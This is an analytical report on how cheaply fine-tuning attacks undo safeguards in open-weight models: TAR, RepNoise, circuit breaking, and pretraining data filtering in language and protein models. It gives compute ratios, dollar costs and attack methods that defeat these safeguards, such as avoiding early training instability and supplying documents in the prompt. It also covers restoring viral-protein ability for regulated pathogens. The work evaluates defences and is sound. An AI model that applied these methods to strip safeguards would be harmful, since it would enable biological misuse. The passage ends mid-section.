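The test attacks were the same ones that undid circuit breaking. Each made ten passes over 541 conversations, or about 170 steps at the usual batch size of 32. The defender's simulated attacks took 38 times as many steps, and each step processed 64 examples, so the defender went through 409,600 examples and the attacker 5,410, a ratio of 76. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the simulated attacks used 9.8 exaFLOPs, which cost $32, and a test attack used 0.13 exaFLOPs. The author calculated all of these figures,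 which leave out the outer loop's own gradients. Including those would raise the ratio further.

TAR performed poorly. After the attacks, 63.9% of harmful prompts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, harmful prompts succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against Llama (14.7%). TAR also lowered the conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Qi and colleagues call the reported benefit for refusals marginal, and they retested only the knowledge version.

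Unlike most of the attacks on the knowledge version, these attacks worked. A shorter attack might have worked just as well, so 76 is a lower limit on the compute ratio.

### Does a longer simulated attack buy proportionally more?

The best evidence on how much extra compute helps comes from an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, who varied the length of the inner loop by training models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then ran a 1,000-step biology attack on each model. In every case, the attacker's prediction error plateaued at a high level before dropping. Training against longer simulated attacks raised the plateau and delayed the drop. The researchers call this a beneficial tradeoff "in which compute can be exchanged for robustness".

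The direction of the effect is clear, but the size isn't. The paper plots the four curves without stating the step at which each plateau ends, so its text doesn't allow a calculation of the marginal return. It is possible to work out what the curves would have to look like. In corrected tests, the 64-step version held for about 500 steps whatever the order of the attacker's data. Taking that as the end of its plateau, the others would have to end at the following points:

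| Inner-loop length | Defender compute | Plateau end if marginal return is 1 | Plateau end if marginal return is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 6.7 exaFLOPs | 70 steps | 187 steps |
| 16 steps | 12.6 exaFLOPs | 131 steps | 256 steps |
| 32 steps | 24.4 exaFLOPs | 254 steps | 356 steps |
| 64 steps | 48.0 exaFLOPs | 500 steps | 500 steps |

This arithmetic is the author's own and assumes 750 rounds in every case and the same batch sizes as before. A marginal return of 1 means the attacker's compute rises in proportion to the developer's. If the 8-step model resisted attack for much longer than 70 steps, the return was below 1 and the extra compute worsened the compute ratio.

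Even exact end points would leave doubts. The experiment used one attack configuration, and the data order can considerably change the outcome of a long attack. A plateau in prediction error is also only an indirect measure of how many WMDP questions the model gets right, which is what matters here. The biggest problem is that a different attack may not produce a plateau at all.

### Why the plateau disappears

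Qi and colleagues found that when a standard attack on a TAR-trained model begins, the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, become enormous. The attacker's first few updates are then so large that they probably wreck the model, and fine-tuning has trouble recovering. If so, the defense works by making fine-tuning unstable at the start, and an attacker who keeps the first updates stable can get around it.

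They tested this with an attack that avoided the instability and needed no extra compute. The prediction error fell smoothly toward zero, with no plateau to lengthen, and the attack largely restored biology accuracy every time. Tamirisa and colleagues' inner-loop experiment didn't include such an attack, so the exchange of compute for robustness holds only for attackers who fine-tune in the way that TAR disrupts.

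Qi and colleagues also measured the compute of their attacks, which makes it possible to calculate compute ratios for attacks that succeeded. Each of these ran for 1,000 steps:

| Attack on the TAR biology model | ExaFLOPs | Outcome | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings, batch of 32 | 0.44 | Best of five runs above 60% | 109 |
| Original settings, batch of 64 | 0.89 | Best of five runs above 60% | 54 |
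| Training a small add-on to the model | 0.71 | Largely restored | 68 |
| Settings that avoid early instability | 0.88 | Largely restored in every run | 55 |
| Only text the developer wanted to keep | 2.5 | Largely restored | 19 |

The author calculated the ratios using 48 exaFLOPs for the defender. They are slightly low because Qi and colleagues' measurements are about 13% higher than the 6ND formula gives.

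The first row most weakens a claim of resistance "for 500 steps". Its 1,000 steps at half the usual batch size process exactly as much text as 500 steps at the full size. With the same amount of compute, the longer attack succeeded at least once in five tries, while the shorter one usually failed. An attacker who needed all five tries would use 2.2 exaFLOPs, for a ratio of 22. The attack that avoids instability is better for someone who wants to succeed the first time, and it costs about $3 at $4 per H100-hour.

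The attack in the last row used text covering biology knowledge that TAR is designed to preserve, so it shouldn't have taught the model anything hazardous. Qi and colleagues conclude that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model and that TAR had only made it hard to reach.

Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in RepNoise (representation noising), a defense by Domenic Rosati and others that pushes a model's activations for harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with five different data orders, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates left the model about as harmful as one without the defense. A run with 10,000 examples took 0.09 exaFLOPs and cost about 30 cents. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples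 also restored much of the harmful behavior, for 10 to 14 cents (the author calculated both prices).

### The corrections and what they cost

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. After correcting the error with their random seeds, Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They point out that 500 steps is still almost eight times as long as the attacks used in training. They also say that attackers can eventually circumvent tamper resistance, and that it should supplement other protections.

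The retrained TAR model also used corrected training data. The conversations meant to preserve the model's general ability had contained a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove, so one part of the training preserved knowledge that another part was meant to suppress. This explains why the first model scored much higher on WMDP when questions were in chat format. The retrained model does not have this weakness.

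But Qi and colleagues found that the retrained model often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" They also tested it on more kinds of tasks than the original paper had. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 4.8%, down from 74.4% for the undefended model, and its success rate on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. On one set of harmful requests unrelated to biology, it complied 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. A developer would have to count these losses along with the $159 of compute, and they would be much larger for a commercial model.

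Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. In the original paper's biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two trained a small add-on instead of the whole model, and these largely broke the safeguard but had little effect on the average. Qi and colleagues called for standardized tests, and TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, has since provided a shared set of attacks and measures.

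### An independent comparison

The most favorable outside evidence on TAR's robustness comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best tampering attack raised the TAR model's biology accuracy from 28% to only 36%, while models trained with the other seven methods ended up between 57% and 71%.

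However, even the largest of these attacks used at most 0.02 exaFLOPs, a twentieth of the compute in a 500-step TAR test (author's own arithmetic). The results show that TAR, unlike the other methods, resists attacks costing a few cents. This is consistent with the finding that it fails against attacks costing a dollar or more.

Che and colleagues also scored each method on how well it removed the target knowledge while preserving everything else, on a scale where the original model scores 0 and a perfect method would score 1. Circuit breaking scored highest, at 0.96. TAR scored lowest, at 0.09, mainly because its answers were barely fluent. On a test of longer written answers, the TAR model scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" because it is easy to prevent harmful behavior in a model with little general ability.

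Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models for 200 rounds of 16 steps with a batch size of 2. That comes to about 0.16 exaFLOPs of simulated attacks, less than a two-hundredth of what Tamirisa and colleagues used (author's own arithmetic, assuming sequences of the maximum length of 512 tokens). The comparison may therefore have understated how well TAR can work. However, Che and colleagues also included the public TAR model and reported the best-scoring version of each method. If the public model was eligible, it also scored no higher than 0.09, and more compute did not fix the problem.

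## Filtering a language model's pretraining data

The safeguards described so far start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer who hasn't yet pretrained the model can instead remove that material from the training text so the model never learns it. The most detailed public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

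EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered versions of it, then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models differed only in their data, so differences in their knowledge came from the filter. Several large companies also filter their training data, but according to a blog post on the project, none had described its method, how much text it removed or how much difference the removal made.

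### How the filter works

The filter targets the biology that the WMDP questions cover. WMDP also comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the team labeled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

Filtering has two stages:

1. **Keyword blocklist.** The language model Llama 3.3 70B went through 15,231 of the hazardous-subject papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. A program then searches every training document and flags any that contains at least two of them. This is plain text search, which needs no GPU.
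2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that sorts text instead of writing it, examines the flagged documents. The team trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. It reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if the estimated probability of hazardous content in any chunk exceeds 1.05%.

In a test on papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier returns many of the harmless ones to the training data.

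Pretraining had a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by an annealing phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist in both phases and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96%. The team also trained a model, called the full pipeline here, with both the blocklist and the classifier in both phases. All models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to reach that total, so filtering didn't reduce training compute.

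### What the filtered models know

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models correctly answered 405 of the biology questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. One drops those 405 questions, leaving 868. The other, called cloze, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers without showing them together, and counts the most probable as the model's choice.

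| Filter | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Full pipeline | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing yields about 25%, so the filtered models are close to chance on cloze but not on multiple choice. Their general ability hardly changed. On MMLU, the strong filter lowered scores by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1, whereas TAR lowered biology scores by 12.6 points.

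The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable, so there was little for the filter to keep out or for an attacker to restore. The team stopped training once the model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. It scored 52.8% on that set, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On cloze questions, it scored only 11 points above chance.

### What the defender spent

One complete training run took 3.14 × 10^22 FLOPs. O'Brien and colleagues calculated this using their measured usage of 8.32 operations per parameter per token, instead of the usual six. Most of the difference comes from repeating some of the forward pass to save memory.

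The full pipeline added 2.62 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83%:

| Part of the filtering | ExaFLOPs |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 133 |
| Distillation (using a larger model's outputs to train the classifier) | 44.5 |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 |
| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 69.2 |
| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 7.8 |
| Published total | 262 |

About 70% of this compute went into building the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Filtering the data for a second model of the same size would take 77 exaFLOPs, or 0.25% of its training run (author's own arithmetic). The weak filter took only 192 exaFLOPs because it didn't use the classifier on the pretraining data.

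Each training run used about 15,632 H100-hours, or five days on 128 processors. At $4 an hour, a run costs $62,500. The team's contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. The released models required four runs of the main phase and eight of the annealing phase, equal to 4.4 complete runs or about 68,000 H100-hours. If the contract paid only for these runs, the price was about $7 an hour. If the hourly price was lower, the rest of the money probably went to trial runs (author's own arithmetic).

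Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or $11,500 at $4 an hour. That is 18% of the GPU-hours of a training run, although the filter accounts for less than 1% of the FLOPs. At the speed the team reached in pretraining, the classifier's 77 exaFLOPs would have taken only 38 GPU-hours (author's own arithmetic), so the processors must have been idle or working slowly most of the time. Better engineering could probably remove most of this cost, but a developer who copied the project as it was would still pay it.

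### How much knowledge the attack restored

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 WMDP papers in two passes, for a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its parameters and twice by training a small add-on. They compared this with ten earlier studies that had tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge in models of at least a billion parameters. None of those studies had used as many steps or examples.

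The attack restored some of the missing knowledge but did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered one's level. O'Brien, announcing the results on a web forum, wrote that performance can improve but remains "well below the no-filtering baseline". EleutherAI also reported that the filtered models were still noticeably worse. The paper plots the scores during the attack without stating the values, so its text doesn't show exactly how much of the gap closed.

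Maiwald and colleagues describe the same result differently, saying that up to 305 million tokens "recover the lost performance". The two descriptions may refer to different thresholds, since the unfiltered model also improved with fine-tuning on the papers. A filtered model could in principle match the unfiltered model's original score but still score lower after both received the same training. But O'Brien and colleagues don't claim full recovery by either standard, so 305 million tokens is better treated as the size of an attack that did not fully recover the lost performance.

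Because the attack fell short, full recovery by the same method would take more compute, which would lower the compute ratios. A better method, such as the low-compute preparation step that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used on these models, could still raise them.

### The two compute ratios

The attack took 12.6 exaFLOPs assuming six operations per parameter per token, or 17.4 exaFLOPs using the 8.32 operations that the team measured in pretraining. The lower figure applies to an attacker with enough memory to avoid repeating the forward pass.

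| What counts as the safeguard | Defender's exaFLOPs | Ratio if the attack took 12.6 | Ratio if the attack took 17.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training run | 22,600 or 31,400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Full pipeline | 262 | 21 | 15 |
| Weak filter | 192 | 15 | 11 |
| Strong filter (rough estimate) | 13 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The author calculated these ratios. The ratio for the whole run is 550 billion tokens divided by 305 million, or about 1,800, assuming both sides use the same number of operations per token. Dividing the published 31,400 exaFLOPs by 12.6 gives 2,500, which is too high.

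The ratio of 1,800 applies only when the filter forces a new pretraining run. Otherwise, the relevant ratio is between 15 and 21. Measured in GPU-hours, however, the filter used almost 300 times as much compute as a 10-hour attack.

O'Brien and colleagues don't state how much compute the strong filter used. The table's estimate assumes that Llama 3.3 70B read each of the 15,231 papers once in full, at about 6,200 tokens per paper and two operations per parameter per token. Checking the terms a second time would add somewhat to this. Even so, the strong filter took about as much compute as the attack it withstood, a closer match than for any other safeguard so far.

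The more expensive filters didn't keep out noticeably more hazardous knowledge, but they returned harmless documents to the training data, which helped on some general tests. The team also tried to strengthen the strong filter by adding false biology to the annealing data. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one subtly wrong version and one obviously wrong version of the WMDP papers. Fine-tuning then raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions slightly more slowly, but other attacks worked as well as before or better. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

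### Why estimates of the attack's price differ

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack costs about $50, and they also write that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The $50 estimate relies on one sentence by O'Brien and colleagues, which gives about 17 hours on two H200 processors for "these attacks". Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs, or 34 GPU-hours. They assign close to 10 of those GPU-hours to a run that updates every parameter, which comes to about $50 at $5 per GPU-hour.

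Maiwald and colleagues' reading of the 17 hours is more plausible than taking the figure as the time for each run, which would mean that one attack takes 34 GPU-hours and costs $170, or about $200 at $6 an hour. Completing 12.6 exaFLOPs in 10 hours requires 35% of the processor's peak speed, which is normal for training, while taking 34 hours would use only 10% (author's own arithmetic).

None of these estimates includes the cost of finding the right text for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create, and suggest that collecting good data for an attack could require experts and cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would be hundreds of times the price of the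 computation.

It is uncertain how much this obstacle would hinder an attacker. The WMDP papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and researchers can apply for access to the collection. Text about actual weapons would be harder to obtain, but the team doesn't know how much the quality of an attacker's data affects the result. Once someone assembles a good dataset, others can copy it for free.

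### Circuit breaking under the same attacks

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training repeatedly searches for disturbances to the model's activations that bring out hazardous knowledge, and trains the model to withstand them. The team chose not to test TAR because it requires a lot of compute and damages the model's other abilities.

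| Attack | Circuit breaking | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the WMDP papers | Back to the unfiltered level after minor tampering | Still below that level after 305 million tokens |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Quickly stops working | No change |
| 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt | More resistant | Less resistant |
| Optimized string of characters in the prompt | Less resistant on average | More resistant on average |
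| Direct changes to activations, cloze test | Less resistant | More resistant |

The team reports that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of those methods, failed within about 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is 1.3 exaFLOPs or roughly $4 (author's own arithmetic).

Changing the filtered models' activations directly was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better. The attack failed on cloze questions, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess between options without teaching them any biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant both to this attack and to attacks that put sample questions in the prompt.

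### Supplying the information in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the user provides it. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of WMDP papers. The models answered them once from memory and once with the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but with the summary they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

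Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous material wherever the material comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when the prompt contained them. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, every defense failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking, and the prompt then provides the knowledge that the filter kept out. An attacker who already has the right documents doesn't need to spend compute training the model on them.

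O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents could read them without a model's help, so the model may add little. That is fair for simple facts, but a novice may not understand a technical paper. The team also designed its questions to be hard for nonexperts without the summary and trivial with it. The test always supplied the right document, so it measured reading comprehension. It didn't cover finding the documents or combining them into a workable plan, which would be harder.

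### Why missing knowledge costs more to restore

Suppression methods such as circuit breaking leave most of the knowledge a model gained in pretraining stored in its weights. They make a fairly small change that blocks access to many facts at once, and fine-tuning only has to reverse that change. An attacker doesn't have to supply all of those facts, because reversing the change for a few examples restores access to others too.

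If a model didn't learn a subject in pretraining, fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge of it. The attacker's text has to contain the facts, and the model has to learn them during fine-tuning. Learning one fact may make related ones easier to learn, but it doesn't teach the model the rest of the subject.

The Wikipedia attack is the clearest evidence for this difference. General encyclopedia text contains little or no specialist virology, so any hazardous knowledge that appeared after training on it must already have been in the weights. This training undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR with permitted text and likewise concluded that the knowledge was still in the weights.

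The same reasoning explains why filtering works poorly against behavior that requires little knowledge. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or to try to fulfill a harmful request, and it can learn the pattern from a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, versions of this model were only slightly more resistant than versions of an unfiltered one, and they were more vulnerable to sample answers in the prompt.

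Filtering out technical knowledge doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a filter was ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggest that success depends on the details of the filter. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used, so outsiders can't tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

The most serious challenge to a simple ranking of missing over suppressed knowledge comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. For some of these models, they also added a suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps, using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's prediction error on such papers down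 to that of an unfiltered twin. The results for the largest model were:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppressing knowledge after pretraining added little, as with the other models described above, but suppressing it during pretraining made recovery take 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone did. When the developer intervenes may therefore matter more than whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed. If suppression starts before the model has learned a subject, an attacker has no complete body of knowledge to uncover.

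The suppression steps would add about 2% to pretraining compute if they used the same batch size as ordinary steps. Recovery takes roughly 1/200 of that added compute, which would cost an attacker about four cents (author's own arithmetic). The developer gets much more resistance for a small increase in training cost, but the attacker's cost is still negligible at this scale.

Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this study, while the models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 305 million. The main reason is probably that the studies used different thresholds for failure. Predicting medical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up from a few papers. Answering a broad set of specialist questions requires facts, and 100,000 tokens is only about 16 WMDP papers of average length, far too few to teach them. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning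 rate and schedule for attacking each model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so some of the resistance they measured could be due to a slower attack.

### Why it still costs far less than pretraining

The attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. Even if full recovery took ten times as many tokens as the attack, it would require less than 1% of the pretraining compute (author's own arithmetic).

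Most of pretraining builds abilities that the filter doesn't affect. The filtered models could still read scientific English and understand questions, and they kept most of their general knowledge of biology. An attacker who downloads such a model already has these abilities and only has to train it on the missing subject.

The attacker can also be much more selective than the defender. The strong filter was set to catch as much as possible, so it removed about 35 million documents from the main phase alone, many of them harmless, while the attacker used only 24,453 papers. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens across both phases, more than 150 times as many as the attack used (author's own arithmetic). The WMDP questions draw on the same kind of papers, so almost all of the attacker's text was relevant to the test.

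A capable model might need even less help to recover the filtered material. One reader of O'Brien's announcement objected that a model could work it out from general science, news reports and other text that a filter would leave in. Preventing this might mean weakening the reasoning that makes the model useful. The 6.9-billion-parameter models provide little evidence about this risk, since they were weak even for their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

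## Filtering viral data from protein models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked models of a single size, so their results don't show whether a filter becomes harder to undo as models grow. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and academia, studied this question in protein models. They pretrained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, then measured how much compute it took to bring the filtered models up to the performance of their unfiltered counterparts.

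A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard types. A protein language model learns from these strings much as a text model learns from sentences. The study used ESM-2, a widely adopted design. In each training step, a program hides some of the letters in a protein and the model predicts them from the rest. Predicting them well requires learning regularities in how proteins are built. Researchers then use the model for other tasks, such as estimating whether a mutation will damage a protein or which parts of the chain touch when it folds.

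Protein models are smaller than leading chatbots, and developers typically release their weights. Abilities that help with vaccine research could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral data out of the training set. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

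### Four nested filters

The training data came from UniRef50, a public database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group, 49.9 million in all. Each entry has a taxonomy label identifying the organism it comes from. Maiwald and colleagues used these labels to build four filters, each of which also removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of data |
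|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses and relatives | All viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viruses | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Eukaryotic hosts | Virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi or other organisms with cell nuclei | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Human hosts | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The team trained the four smaller sizes on the unfiltered data and on all four filtered versions. At 3 billion parameters, it trained only an unfiltered model and one for each of the two broadest filters. Every model trained for 150,000 steps on about 315 billion tokens. As in the language model study, filtering therefore didn't reduce the compute used in training.

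### What the models lost

The study mainly measures prediction error, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct amino acid. For mutations, the study compares the model's ranking of mutant proteins with laboratory measurements using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins, all-virus filter | Added error, viruses-and-relatives filter | Change in mutation correlation, all-virus filter |
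|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

The author calculated the third column by adding two published differences. An added error of 0.259 means the largest model assigns the correct amino acid about 23% less probability than its twin does, on a geometric average. The drop in mutation correlation is statistically significant only for the two largest models.

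Filtering hardly affected the models' performance on non-viral proteins. Prediction error stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' at every model size, and the largest model became slightly better at predicting which parts of these proteins touch.

Retroviruses, a single family, account for about 78% of the error that the all-virus filter added to the largest model on viral proteins. They are also the only family for which the model's mutation predictions clearly got worse. The unfiltered models were better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, so filtering could reduce performance more there.

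### What recovery took

To restore the missing abilities, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens. These proteins were less than a fifth of the sequences that the viruses-and-relatives filter had removed.

The table gives the compute at which models trained with the viruses-and-relatives filter matched their unfiltered twins. The results are again ranges between checkpoints:

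| Parameters | Language modeling, exaFLOPs | Cost | Steps | Share of pretraining compute | Mutation effects, exaFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Up to 500 | Up to 0.04% | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 | 1,000–1,500 | 0.08–0.13% | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 3,500–4,000 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 3,000–5,000 | 0.25–0.42% | 4.8–7.1 |

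The exaFLOP figures and the costs for the largest model come from Maiwald and colleagues. The other costs, the shares and most of the step counts are the author's own calculations, which assume the study's 34% utilization and $4 per H100-hour. On the same assumptions, recovering mutation prediction in the largest model would cost $16 to $23.

The paper's compute formula adds a term for attention to the usual 6ND:

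C = (6N + 12 × L × s × d) × D

Here L is the number of layers, s the maximum sequence length of 1,024 tokens, and d the width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) lists 33 layers and a width of 1,280 for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The recovery fraction for that model works out as follows (author's own arithmetic):

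- Parameters: 6 × 650 million = 3.9 billion operations per token.
- Attention: 12 × 33 × 1,024 × 1,280 = 0.52 billion operations per token.
- Pretraining: 4.42 billion × 315 billion tokens = 1,390 exaFLOPs.
- Recovery fraction: 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs out of 1,390, or 0.29% to 0.33%.

The compute per token cancels out and each fine-tuning batch was one-eighth the size of a pretraining batch, so the fraction also equals the number of fine-tuning steps divided by 1.2 million. The formula somewhat overstates the compute for attention, since most proteins are much shorter than 1,024 amino acids, but that doesn't affect the fraction.

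### The price for dangerous viruses

The language modeling figures in the table overstate how long recovery would take for an attacker interested in human disease. They cover viruses that infect bacteria and viruses that the database doesn't classify, and recovery took longest on this group.

The 650-million-parameter model needed 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6, to recover its performance on pathogens on government control lists. It had recovered on other human-infecting viruses and influenza A by the first checkpoint, so recovery there took no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs, or $2 (dollar figures are the author's own conversions). The group that took the longest therefore needed at least seven times as much compute as these two.

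This is surprising, because human-infecting viruses outside the control lists accounted for 82% of the error that the all-virus filter added at this size. Even a large loss can evidently be easy to reverse. One possible reason is that retroviruses dominate this group, and a model trained on many proteins from one family can quickly learn what they have in common.

### How recovery compute grows with size

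The growth exponent summarizes how recovery compute changes between two model sizes:

growth exponent = ln(R2/R1) ÷ ln(N2/N1)

R is recovery compute and N is the number of parameters. With an exponent of 1, a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to restore. Compute per token also rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an exponent near 1 means that models of both sizes need about the same number of tokens.

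| Increase in parameters | Language modeling | Mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million to 650 million | 1.5 to 1.9 | At least 0.9 |
| 650 million to 3 billion | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

These exponents are the author's own arithmetic. Each range combines the most extreme values that the checkpoints allow.

Larger models did not recover from fewer tokens, though Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to. They improved more after the same number of fine-tuning steps, but they started further behind unfiltered models of the same size, because added parameters improve an unfiltered model's knowledge of viruses much more than a filtered one's. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for models trained with the all-virus filter. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the average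 gap in prediction error nearly doubled, which outweighed the larger models' faster learning.

The paper concludes that larger models need a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover. For language modeling, the evidence is clear between 150 million and 650 million parameters, where the steps needed rose from at most 1,500 to more than 3,000, but inconclusive above that. The 650-million-parameter model recovered between steps 3,500 and 4,000, and the 3-billion-parameter model between steps 3,000 and 5,000, so the larger one may have needed fewer tokens. The team scored the largest model at only four checkpoints on this task. They scored it at more checkpoints for mutation effects, where it did need more tokens than the next largest model.

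The amount of training needed to undo filtering also depends on the threshold for recovery. If a filtered model has to match an unfiltered model of the same size, the target rises with size. For an attacker who needs a fixed level of ability, the target is the same at every size. A larger filtered model starts with better viral predictions and learns faster, so it would probably reach that level with fewer tokens than a small one, although each token would take more compute.

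### Whether the recovery was complete

A model could match its twin's average score and still do worse on individual tests. After 5,000 steps, each model was more than 0.05 below its twin on at most two of the 45 mutation tests, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. At 650 million parameters, recovery also raised prediction error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than filtering had changed it but far less than the viral gap that recovery closed.

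In a stricter check, the team trained unfiltered, filtered and recovered versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins held out from this training, the filtered model's correlation was 0.063 below the unfiltered model's, while the recovered model's was within 0.001 of it. A user adapting a model for a specialized purpose would therefore lose little by starting from the recovered one.

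In the same experiment, training the filtered protein model only on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a separate set of viral tests, unrelated to any viral protein in the team's training measurements, it closed 33% of the gap. By contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia gave the filtered language models in the previous section no hazardous knowledge.

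Part of this gain comes from general skill at ranking mutations, which carries over to viruses. The unfiltered model also improved from the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the permitted data didn't replace the missing viral data. But someone can still improve the filtered model's viral predictions somewhat without any viral sequences.

### A filter that costs almost nothing

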